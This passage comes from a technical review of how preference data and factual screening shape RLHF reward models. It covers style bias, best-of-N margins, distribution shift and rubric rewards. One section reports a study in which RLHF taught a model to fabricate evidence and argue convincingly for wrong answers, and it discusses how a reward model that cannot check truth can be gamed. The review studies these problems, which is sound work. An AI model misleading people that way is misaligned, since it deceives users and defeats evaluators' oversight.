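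We can't attribute these results to screening, because the studies didn't compare models trained on screened and unscreened pairs. Some of the preference for longer responses may also come from the language model that the reward model was trained from. For example, Wu's reward model gave longer responses higher scores even after half of its labels had been swapped at random.

The consequences for policies are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues compared reward models trained on four datasets with the policies trained on their scores. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with performance on other tasks (p = 0.07). This is suggestive, but it is based on very few models.

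### Do reward models exaggerate people's tastes?

Liu and colleagues tested reward models on wrong answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models had the same stylistic preferences as people. The researchers used a language model to rewrite responses to be longer, more structured, more flattering, vaguer or heavier in jargon, while keeping the content as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

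The preferences of reward models and AI judges differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons. The four reward models, all trained on Skywork data, differed most often on vagueness and jargon (more than 50%) and least often on list-like structure (about 15%). The five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred only 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models favored jargon far more than people did. The researchers suggest that reward models turn small imbalances in the data into strong preferences.

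That would be worrying for screened data, where even a weak shared preference could decide many pairs. But the study doesn't establish that the imbalance caused the preference. Responses full of jargon may have had other qualities that judges liked, and the reward models' preferences may have come from earlier training. When the researchers fine-tuned reward models on pairs that penalized the features, the conflict decreased for jargon and vagueness, so training data does affect the preferences.

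### The dispute over misleading answers

A reward model that can't detect substance at all is the extreme case of dilution. A well-known experiment appears to show what happens to a policy trained with such a model, but researchers disagree about how to interpret the results.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama 2 to answer questions about long stories. For each question, the model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the story in front of them.

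People approved of the model's answers more often after reinforcement learning, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, and from 41.0% to 65.1% with one trained on judgments of this specific task. The trained models were better at inventing evidence and making consistent arguments for wrong answers. In a similar programming experiment, people also accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained.

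Critics later examined the code and found that the reward models had never seen the stories, so they could score how convincing an argument sounded but not whether it was true. The policy saw only the beginning of each story, and the critics estimated that this was too little to find the answer in 86–88% of cases. It could do little to raise its reward except argue more persuasively.

The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both it and the policy the full story. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen in the original experiment. The critics had also switched to a newer Llama model and changed the prompts. When they kept these changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it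 may not fully explain why the policy became misleading.

Wen and colleagues responded that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward models to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. The critics did not repeat the tests with people, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. So the original finding is still an example of what can happen if a reward model has no access to the truth, but it's weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

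It also isn't evidence about screening, because the policy gave plenty of wrong answers and the reward model could not detect them. After a factual screen, a reward model might be able to detect wrong answers but would have no examples of judges rejecting them. Both situations remove correctness from the training signal, but a reward model trained on screened data may still retain factual information from its earlier training, so the outcome could be much less severe.

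### Large gaps can also teach shortcuts

Pairs with a large quality gap may also lead the reward model to learn style instead of substance, because the two responses often come from different models with different styles.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied a cheap way to make preference data without a judge. A large and a small model from the same family answer every prompt, and the large model's response is always treated as the preferred one. The researchers asked how often a single stylistic feature, such as the presence of headings, was enough to identify the preferred response.

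Suppose that the large model uses the feature in a fraction p of its responses and the small model in a fraction q. If only one response has the feature, we guess that it came from the model that uses it more. If both have it or neither does, we flip a coin. When p is larger than q, this is correct with probability

p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q).

In general, the accuracy is ½ + ½|p − q|. If one model uses headings in 80% of its responses (p = 0.8) and the other in 30% (q = 0.3), headings alone identify the preferred response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. A shortcut can also exist when both models use headings equally often overall. For example, the large model might use them more often than the other model for mathematics but less often for code, and a reward model that recognizes the subject could exploit both differences.

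The proof assumes that the two responses are independent, but the formula holds without that assumption if p and q are the shares of preferred and rejected responses that have the feature. If both responses come from the same model, these shares can differ only because of judges' choices or chance. Screened pairs from a single model therefore avoid this shortcut.

In practice, models can differ greatly in formatting. On grade-school math problems, a simple classifier that used only formatting features, not length, had an AUROC of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random preferred response above a random rejected one, so for the second pair, formatting alone was enough to separate preferred responses from rejected ones.

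A small OLMo 2 model improved by an average of 4.80 percentage points on four benchmarks when trained on pairs of responses written by many models and ranked by an AI judge. When the pairs came from only two models, its score fell by an average of 0.14 points, even though the trained models could much more easily tell preferred responses from rejected ones.

The judge could explain some of this difference, since it can prefer the smaller model's response when that response is better. To separate the two explanations, Curci and colleagues used nine models without a judge. This raised the average gain for three of the four models they trained, in one case from 0.82 to 2.00 points, but the results were still well below those with a judge. They didn't remove the stylistic features and retrain, so they have only indirect evidence that these features caused the poor results.

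Other evidence favors large gaps. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, found that performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems improved steadily as the gap in ability between the two models grew. The benefit seemed to come from more coherent reasoning in the preferred responses rather than from correct final answers. The results may differ because a larger gap in ability brings more useful differences in reasoning as well as more differences in style.

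Even pairs that contrast true and false statements can contain stylistic clues. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts, reports that in one set of pairs about factual accuracy, responses with section headings had 2.8 times the odds of being preferred. Words such as "renowned" and "famous" were more common in the rejected responses. A reward model could therefore do better than chance on a test of factual accuracy without checking any facts. This risk depends on whether style predicts the label, which can happen with large or small differences in substance.

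### When style is what people want

A preference for longer or better-formatted answers isn't always a mistake. In the invented model, style has a true weight of 0.3, so a reward model that ignored it would be wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) doesn't treat every preference for length as a bias. Its goal is for length not to affect the reward when correctness is the same, so that a long wrong answer never scores higher than a short correct one.

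That standard makes sense for the grade-school math problems in the study, but it's too strict for many other requests. Someone who asks for a detailed explanation may be right to prefer the longer of two correct answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier research in which two methods of removing length bias made reward models less accurate overall. On prompts where people preferred the longer response, the methods more than doubled the failure rate.

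*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate AI responses, found that people gave more weight to length when the prompt was longer or the topic was controversial. Model identity and response position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding seven measurable text features raised this only to 22.6%, so simple surface features explained a small part of what people liked.

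A reward model could give length the right weight on average and still weight it wrongly for most prompts. This may be the strongest reason to collect comparisons between equally correct responses. If these pairs cover a wide enough range of requests and users, a reward model could learn from them when a style is appropriate.

*RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark in which all responses to a prompt are equally correct and only the style the user wants varies. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in about 70% of pairs. A reward model can therefore score lists and long answers too highly and still be bad at identifying which style a user asked for.

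### The missing experiment

To test whether a factual screen makes this problem worse, researchers would need a candidate pool in which they know whether each response is correct. They would then create three sets of pairs from it: one from all the responses, one from only the factually correct responses, and one from only the responses with the highest combined score for substance and style. All three sets would need the same prompts, judges and number of labels.

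A set of unscreened pairs with the same quality gaps as the factually screened ones would also be useful. Without it, a difference between the reward models could come from noisier labels rather than from the lack of false statements.

The researchers could then test every reward model on pairs like those in RM-Bench, which set style against correctness. If the dilution argument is right, the model trained on factually correct responses should do worst when the wrong answer has the better style. The model trained on responses with the highest combined scores should give style less weight, and might even penalize it. If all the models did equally well, that would suggest that reward models already measure substance accurately enough that the screen doesn't matter.

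## How the reward model scores responses the screen would have removed

A reward model trained only on responses that passed a factual screen still has to score responses that would have failed it, because the policy keeps producing them. Without labels on such responses, the reward model has to extrapolate, and its scores depend on trends among the responses that passed, the underlying language model's earlier training, and any other data in the training mixture.

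Trends learned from screened responses can lead the reward model to give high scores to bad responses that the screen would have removed. Suppose judges comparing correct answers prefer the ones with exact dates and names. That is reasonable when the dates are right, but a reward model that learns this preference may also give a high score to a fabricated answer full of exact dates.

Knowledge from earlier training can counteract this. On the factuality test in *RewardBench 2*, Claude Opus 4, a general-purpose model used as a judge, picked the accurate response out of four 82.7% of the time. The best Skywork reward model scored 84.6%, and guessing would score 25%. But the test includes only responses whose accuracy two AI judges agreed on, so these models would probably do worse on errors that an AI checker had missed.

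Other data can help too. OpenAI's synthetic comparisons about hallucinations, for example, gave GPT-4's reward model some labels on false responses.

### The errors that survive

Real screens also let some errors through. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates contain an error, and a checker catches 90% of these without rejecting any sound response. This leaves 820 candidates, 20 of them faulty. If the team pairs responses at random, the share of pairs with exactly one faulty response falls from 32% to 4.8%. The team would need almost seven times as many labels to get the same number of these pairs.

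The 20 remaining errors are the ones the checker missed, so they are probably subtler than the rest, and annotators may miss them too. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers overlooked many factual errors even in unscreened answers, especially assertive ones. But people and software don't always miss the same errors. A checker built on the model that wrote the answers may get the same facts wrong, while a nurse reading the same answer might spot a wrong dose immediately.

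Suppose annotators notice 70% of the errors that the checker would catch but only 30% of the errors it misses. Among 10,000 unscreened pairs, they would notice the error in about 2,100 of the 3,200 pairs with one faulty response. Among 10,000 screened pairs, they would notice it in about 140 of the 476 such pairs. Screening therefore reduces the number of labels that reflect a noticed error by a factor of about 15.

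In the other 330 or so screened pairs, annotators choose on other grounds. If they prefer the faulty response in more than about 71% of these, perhaps because it sounds more confident, faulty responses will win most of the 476 comparisons. The reward model would then learn to favor the errors from the few contrasts that remain.

### The reward that best-of-N data induce

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyze how the make-up of the candidate pool affects what a reward model learns. In their setup, a team samples N responses, labels the best one "chosen" and labels one of the others "rejected". They assume the judge always identifies the best response, so their theory leaves out the label noise that makes near-ties unreliable.

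In the simplest version, the team draws the rejected response separately from the same pool. With unlimited data, the learned score of a response y is

r(y) = log(chance of drawing y as the chosen response / chance of drawing y as the rejected response) + a constant for the prompt.

Let F be the share of the pool that is no better than y. For y to be the best of N, the other N − 1 responses must all be worse, which has a probability of about F^(N−1) if no single response is common. The formula then simplifies to

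r(y) = (N − 1) log F + a constant.

The reward model's scores rank responses correctly, but the margin between two scores depends only on where the responses rank within the pool, not on how much better one is.

| Responses compared, by percentile in the pool | Margin, N = 2 | Margin, N = 4 | Margin, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th and 70th | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.8 |
| 30th and 10th | 1.10 | 3.30 | 16.5 |
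| 90th and 10th | 2.20 | 6.59 | 33.0 |

A larger N widens every margin, and a wider margin makes a pair easier to order because the order stays correct under a larger estimation error. The margin also grows with the "between mass", the share of the pool that ranks between the two responses. On this theory, keeping plenty of mediocre responses in the pool should therefore help a reward model separate harmful responses from acceptable ones.

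The margin depends on where the two responses fall in the pool as well as on how much of the pool lies between them. In each of the first two rows of the table, 20% of the pool lies between the responses, but the margin is more than four times as wide near the bottom of the pool as near the top. If the team instead draws the rejected response as the worst of a separate set of N, the score becomes (N − 1) log(F / (1 − F)) and those two margins are equal.

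Suppose a screen removes the worst 20% of the pool. Responses that were at the 50th and 30th percentiles move to 37.5 and 12.5. By the same formula with N = 4, the margin between them rises from 1.5 to 3.3, although neither response has changed. A removed response has zero chance of being chosen or rejected, so its ratio is 0/0 and the data don't define a score for it.

Teams usually take the rejected response from the same N candidates. The better response is then always preferred, so the model can keep lowering its loss by widening the margins, and there is no finite solution unless something limits the scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with such a limit, the learned margins approach those of the simpler version as N grows. If the team picks the rejected response at random, their bound on the discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1). The guarantee is weakest at N = 2, the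 ordinary case of comparing two responses.

### Coverage of the comparisons that matter

Wide margins don't help if the training pairs leave out the comparisons that the reward model will later face. Pukdee and colleagues measure this coverage with a quantity they call connectivity. Take any two reward functions f and g that the model could represent, and calculate how much they disagree about the margin of each pair:

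connectivity = the smallest possible value of (average squared disagreement on training pairs / average squared disagreement on test pairs).

If connectivity is low, two reward models can look almost the same on the training data and still disagree badly on the test.

In the extreme case, a perfect factual screen removes every false response, so the preference pairs contain only true ones. Two reward models that give identical scores to all true responses then fit those pairs equally well, even if one puts false responses at the bottom and the other puts them at the top. If the model class allows both, connectivity is zero for any test that compares true responses with false ones.

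For an imperfect screen, the paper's upper limit on connectivity is proportional to p^N + p, where p is the share of the pool below some quality cutoff. If every faulty response ranks below every sound one, the checker in the earlier example reduces p from 20% to 2.4%. With N = 4, this lowers the limit by a factor of about eight.

An earlier paper by the same researchers introduced margin and connectivity. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all of them on pairs from UltraFeedback.

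| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 dataset | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit posts) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The reward model trained on SHP beat the first two despite SHP's narrower margins, which supports the idea that coverage matters. But the safety dataset has a narrower margin and lower connectivity than Anthropic's, yet its reward model was slightly more accurate. Four datasets are also too few to establish a pattern, and the UltraFeedback model had an advantage because its test data resembled its training data.

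Increasing N widens margins but tends to reduce connectivity, because the chosen responses all come from the top of the pool and the data rarely include comparisons between two middling ones. The later paper's theorem doesn't quite prove its claim that this loss is exponential in N, because the upper bound includes a term, p, that doesn't depend on N. Measured connectivity did fall as N rose in both simulated data and UltraFeedback.

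The best N therefore depends on how many labels a team can collect. In the simulation, a large N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs upward, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, a small N eventually matched the accuracy of a large N but never exceeded it. Training on 2,048 pairs made with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs made with N = 2. The N = 2 set required half as many generated responses but four times as many labels.

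### Changing the candidate pool

Pukdee and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the mix of responses in the pool, which is the closest their work comes to testing a screen. They used three sets of prompts: PKU-SafeRLHF for safety, GSM8K for grade-school mathematics and UltraFeedback for general requests. For each prompt, they chose a band of scores covering 30% of the pool and made responses in that band either more or less common. Under their sampling procedure, the band's share rises from 30% to about 68% or falls to about 8%.

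They then sampled four responses per prompt from the altered pool and paired the best with one of the other three at random. They trained each reward model on 512 such pairs and averaged the results over 10 runs.

| Test | What lowered accuracy | What raised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Adding high-scoring responses; removing low-scoring ones | Adding low-scoring responses |
| Mathematics | Adding high-scoring responses | Removing middle-scoring responses |
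| General requests | Adding responses from the middle or top of the range | Removing responses from the same region |

Adding high-scoring responses lowered accuracy in all three cases. For safety, removing most of the low-scoring responses, much as a score screen would, also lowered it. The researchers attribute the safety result to a loss of between mass, the mediocre responses that fall between the harmful and acceptable ones compared in the safety test. A simpler explanation is that a pool with more low-scoring responses contains more examples of what the reward model has to reject. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but a screen would remove both the mediocre responses and the examples to reject.

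The generator was already good at the mathematics problems, so most of its responses scored around 25, the average for correct responses in the test. Incorrect responses in the test averaged around 15. Removing responses from the middle of the pool left a larger share at the bottom, nearer to those incorrect responses. Thinning out the middle also helped on general requests, so removing responses doesn't always hurt; the effect depends on which comparisons the reward model will have to make.

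All the training labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, not from people. This matters most for mathematics, where that model often scored wrong answers above right ones. Pukdee and colleagues kept a test pair only if the correct answer scored at least 2 points higher, so the test excludes pairs that Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked incorrectly.

They also trained only the final linear layer, which turns the language model's internal representation into a score. The rest of the model stayed frozen, so it couldn't lose knowledge or learn new ways to recognize errors. A reward model trained in full, on many more pairs, might respond differently to the same changes. They also selected responses by overall score, whereas a fact-check would select them by accuracy, regardless of how well they were written.

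### The same pair can get different scores from different data

If people's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, a screen can change which of two responses the reward model scores higher, even when both pass the screen. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-fitting reward model then depends on the policy that generated the training responses. The fitted scores match each response's average win rate against the policy's other responses, but not necessarily the result of each individual comparison.

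In an invented example, response A is plain and correct, B is polished but slightly less accurate, and C is crude and wrong. Judges prefer A to B 55% of the time and A to C 70%. They prefer B to C 95% of the time because B's polish stands out next to C. If the three responses are equally common in the data, B has the highest average win rate, and the best-fitting scores put it about 0.23 above A. The reward model therefore predicts that B beats A 56% of the time, although judges prefer A.

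If a screen removes C, only the comparison between A and B remains, and the fitted scores put A ahead by 0.20. Here the screen fixes a mistake, but with different preferences it could just as easily create one by removing a third response that had kept two others in the right order.

Pukdee and colleagues' earlier paper describes the same effect through the training loss, which weights errors on each pair by how often that pair appears in the data. They tested this on simulated preferences that no Bradley-Terry model could fit. Even with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for preferences that such a model could fit.

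Munos and colleagues recommend training a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people would prefer. Such a model doesn't have to give each response a single score, so with enough data its predictions don't depend on how often each pair occurs. It would still have to extrapolate to pairs that a screen had excluded entirely.

### What happens when the policy moves

The policy also changes during training, so its responses drift away from those the reward model was trained on. This can lead to over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that labeling more of the starting policy's responses doesn't necessarily solve this. If the reward model can't represent people's preferences perfectly, even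 unlimited labels on those responses give the best fit for the starting policy, which is generally not the best fit for the later one.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same labels, giving each pair more weight if the current policy is more likely to write it. The weight is

(new probability of both responses) / (original probability of both responses).

On a summarization task, this method raised a small model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a stronger reward model. The reweighting itself may have contributed little to this gain. To stop a few pairs from dominating, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times as likely counted less than 2% more. They also changed the penalty that keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself. In a separate single run, that change alone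 raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

Reweighting also can't undo a screen, because removed responses never appear in the training data and so have no labels to reweight. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds how much the reward model's error can grow when the policy moves to responses that were rare in the training data, but it assumes that none of them had zero probability there. A perfect screen gives every false response zero probability, so the assumption fails if the policy writes one.

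*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) gives an example of a reward model extrapolating badly. The model was trained to judge how well a simulated robot fed a patient, and almost all of the training examples showed the spoon in front of the patient's face. It learned that a smaller signed distance from the mouth was better. That is true in front of the face, but the rule also gives a high score to a spoon behind the head, where the distance is negative.

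The reward model was right on 97.6% of test pairs, but a robot trained on its scores succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. In another task, where a robot arm had to reach a target, the reward model's accuracy was 96.6% and the success rate was 10%. These reward models had no pretraining, on language or anything else, from which they could have learned what a head is, so they are a much more extreme case than a modern chatbot's reward model. Still, a team that tests its reward model only on screened pairs would miss the same kind of failure.

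### Recent tests on unfamiliar responses

More recent results for language models are mixed. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad type, using training labels from a weaker model. A Qwen model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than the weaker model on new pairs from the same dataset, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another harmlessness dataset.

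Le and colleagues then added a penalty that kept the model's internal representations close to those it had before reward training. This improved transfer in many cases. For models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the advantage over the baseline rose from 0.60 to 4.41 points, though one model trained on HelpSteer3 still did worse than the baseline on Anthropic's data. The improvement fits the idea that pretraining helps a reward model judge unfamiliar responses, and that training on a narrow dataset can reduce that benefit.

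*RewardBench 2* found that a reward model with a good benchmark score can produce a much worse policy if the two are built on base models from different families. A test on a fixed set of responses therefore doesn't show how a reward model will score a particular policy's responses.

Similarity to the training data doesn't guarantee reliable scores either. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), some policies produced responses that were closer on average to the reward model's training data, but the scores from a group of reward models differed more on those responses. The study measured distance from the center of the training data, which is weak evidence of whether the data included the relevant contrasts. For example, a subtly false answer may look almost identical to the true answers in a screened dataset.

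*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports training a small Qwen model on scores from a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, even as the answers changed. A judge can therefore stay accurate as the policy changes, at least in a short run on questions with an answer key. But this judge was built to estimate correctness, and a reward model trained on screened pairs has no correctness labels.

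### When a wrong score does damage

A reward model doesn't need precise scores for every false response. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) analyzes which scoring mistakes affect a policy during reinforcement learning. If a bad response scores below the policy's average, training generally makes it less likely, so it hardly matters whether the score is slightly too low or far too low. A mistake also has little effect if the policy almost never writes the response.

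The damage comes from bad responses that score too high, because the policy may learn to produce them. Even a middling score can slow training by drawing the policy toward mediocre responses. For the same reason, scoring a mediocre response too low can sometimes help.

By this analysis, a factual screen does little harm on prompts where the policy is almost always right. It matters more where one response in five contains an error, as in the earlier count, because the policy will write many such responses and the reward model must score them below average without having learned to from its labels. Even a rare error may not stay harmless as training continues. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong scores have little effect if the responses start with a probability below a certain limit, but that limit shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The proof covers a simplified policy with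 a single prompt, so a team can't use it to work out how long it can safely train.

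## The case for comparing only strong responses

A reward model trained without bad responses may score them too high, but there is still a serious argument for leaving them out. By the time a team starts reinforcement learning, its policy mostly writes good responses, so the reward model is mainly used to distinguish good responses from slightly better ones. Pairs with an obviously bad response contribute little to this because the reward model soon orders them correctly by a wide margin. Thousands more comparisons between a correct diagnosis and gibberish would hardly change it.

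Shang and colleagues' analysis showed that mistakes about bad responses are also often harmless, so they built a measure of accuracy that ignores a misranked pair if the rejected response still scored below the policy's average. When they trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, this measure was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would improve a policy most. Neither measure predicted this well, though, as the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

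### How much the top of the range matters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, turned the argument into a theorem. They rank the starting policy's responses by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The reward model in their theory gives out the same range of scores but assigns some of them to the wrong responses. Reinforcement learning ideally reweights responses by e^(score/β), so if q(u) is the true quality of the response that scores u, the trained policy's average quality is

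∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

This average is also the trained policy's win rate, the chance that its response beats a random one from the starting policy. With β = 0.1, the highest-scoring response gets about 150 times the weight of the median response, and the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight. An error near the top of the reward model's ranking therefore does much more harm than the same error near the bottom.

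Zhang and colleagues compared several patterns of error. In one, the reward model ranks the best responses correctly but reverses the order of the rest. In another, it reverses the order of only the best responses. Their formula gives the following win rates when the best responses are the top tenth. Divergence here means KL divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained policy's responses. Best-of-N reaches a divergence of 2.0 at about N = 20 and 2.9 at about N = 50.

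| Divergence from the starting policy | All ranked correctly | Only the top tenth ranked correctly | Only the top tenth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 81% | 49% | 80% |
| 1.3 | 90% | 64% | 89% |
| 2.0 | 95% | 84% | 92% |
| 2.4 | 97% | 93% | 93% |
| 2.9 | 98% | 97% | 92% |

A reward model that ranks only the top tenth of responses correctly performs poorly at low divergence but comes within a point of the optimum at a divergence of 2.9. At 2.4, misranking the top tenth lowers performance as much as misranking the other nine tenths. If the model ranks the top 40% correctly, reversing the order of the rest never lowers performance by more than five points.

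The table also shows that the argument depends on how far training goes. When divergence is small, mistakes in the bottom nine-tenths are much more damaging. Reversing the ranking within the top tenth also can't cause a collapse, since even the worst response in that tenth beats 90% of the pool. A collapse requires errors across more of the range, such as a reversed ranking within the top half, which would eventually drive the policy toward the median response.

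### Bad responses that score well

In the error pattern that favors comparing only strong responses, the reward model misorders poor responses only among themselves. Even when 90% of responses are in the wrong order, they all still score below the top tenth. The calculation therefore assumes that the reward model can keep bad responses out of the top scores, but a factual screen makes this uncertain.

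Suppose instead that the reward model ranks the worst 1% of responses above all the others and orders the remaining 99% perfectly. The same formula gives a win rate of 81% at a divergence of 1.3, 78% at 2.0 and 60% at 2.9, and the win rate keeps falling as training continues. The theorem still holds, because the weight still goes to the highest-scoring responses, but those aren't necessarily good. A reward model can't keep bad responses out of the top without some way of recognizing them.

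*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes a similar failure. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, raising N improves accuracy at first and then reduces it. For normally distributed scores, the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring correct one at roughly

N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

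Suppose correct answers score 1.5 points higher than wrong ones on average, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 respectively. The reward model then ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 80% of the time, yet wrong answers catch up at around N = 90. A reward model never trained on wrong answers might well give them more scattered scores, although this is a conjecture.

The theory in *Chasing the Tail* also assumes that the score depends only on true quality, so two equally good responses always get the same score. This assumption leaves out shortcuts, such as a preference for lists or confident wording.

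### The rubric experiments

Strong responses are rare in a starting policy's output, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. In their main experiments, they used rubrics instead of fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model to these responses. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria weighted from 1 to 3, and GPT-4.1 mini checked which criteria a response met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. To refine a rubric, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two responses and asked it to improve the criteria so they separated strong responses better.

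The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on these rewards. GPT-4.1 then compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. They also used HealthBench, which grades health answers against criteria curated by experts.

| How the team refined the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair of good responses | 22.4% | 0.291 |
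| One pair of great responses | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs of great responses | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs of great responses from diverse models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The good responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the great ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse ones from 16 leading models. The rise from 22.4% to 26.5% is the fairest test of the argument, because only the quality of the pair changed. The higher figures also reflect more rounds of refinement, and the experiment didn't include a rubric refined on four good pairs for comparison.

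The researchers attribute the gains to better accuracy on strong responses. On pairs of these responses, the unrefined rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, compared with 49.2% for those refined on four great pairs. Ties counted as errors, so random guessing isn't the right comparison. The rubrics refined on diverse responses produced the best policy, even though they were slightly less accurate on these pairs, at 47.9%. They were the most accurate on pairs of weaker responses, at 69.8%, so accuracy on strong responses probably doesn't fully explain the gains.

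A rubric can also keep its standards for bad responses when it is refined to separate good ones. One prompt described a girl with pain near the inner corner of her eye, chills and double vision, which suggested a dangerous blood clot behind the eye. Two strong answers scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric separated them with a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. It also kept 3 points for the correct diagnosis and added 3 for avoiding an incorrect one, so a wrong diagnosis would lose at least 6 of the 27 points. GPT-4.1 wrote these criteria without seeing a response that got the diagnosis wrong. A Bradley-Terry label on the same two answers would record only which one the judge preferred.

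The paper's appendix tests Bradley-Terry reward models, and the results go against the argument. GPT-4.1 labeled pairs written by the starting policy and pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on the policy's own pairs led to a win rate of 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for the stronger Gemini pairs. The HealthBench score was also lower with the Gemini pairs, at 0.280 compared with 0.304. Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score was 0.303, about the same as with the policy's pairs alone. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features from the stronger responses that appeal to an AI judge.

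This is close to comparing only strong responses from another model, but the two sets differed in who wrote the responses as well as in quality. The researchers also note that other teams have trained good reward models on such responses using far more data, in one case up to 20 million samples.

### Pairing rules for reward models

An older approach includes bad responses. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 responses to each prompt and used an existing preference model to pick the best and the worst. They added these pairs to human-labeled data and trained a new reward model on the mixture. They reasoned that the existing model is least likely to mislabel a pair when the gap in quality is very wide. If the model's estimate of every preference probability is within ε of the truth, and the pool eventually contains a pair whose winner is certain, the label is correct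 with probability at least 1 − 2ε as the number of responses, N, grows. For an ε of 0.05, that probability is at least 90%.

On a dataset of summaries, they compared this with two other ways of adding pairs. They measured each reward model's accuracy on human labels and used the model to pick the best of 64 summaries. The win rate is how often that pick beat a single summary from the same policy.

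| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate of the chosen summary |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best and random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best and worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Choosing the best of 64 responses tests judgment at the top of the range, yet training on the pairs with the worst responses improved that choice most. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that training on bad responses does little to help in choosing among good ones. But the experiment didn't include pairs of two strong responses, and some of the gain came from using the policy's own responses instead of those in the human dataset.

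Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested such pairs in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They generated responses from 30 models, chose two per prompt by various rules and had an AI judge score them from 1 to 5. They then used each dataset to train a reward model and, separately, a policy by direct preference optimization. The gains below are in percentage points, on RewardBench 2 for reward models and on the average of four benchmarks for policies.

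| Pairing rule | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Reward model gain | Policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Two strong responses (DTS) | 4.86 | 4.58 | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| Two strong responses (MaxMinLCB) | 4.86 | 4.68 | 23.0 | 1.6 |
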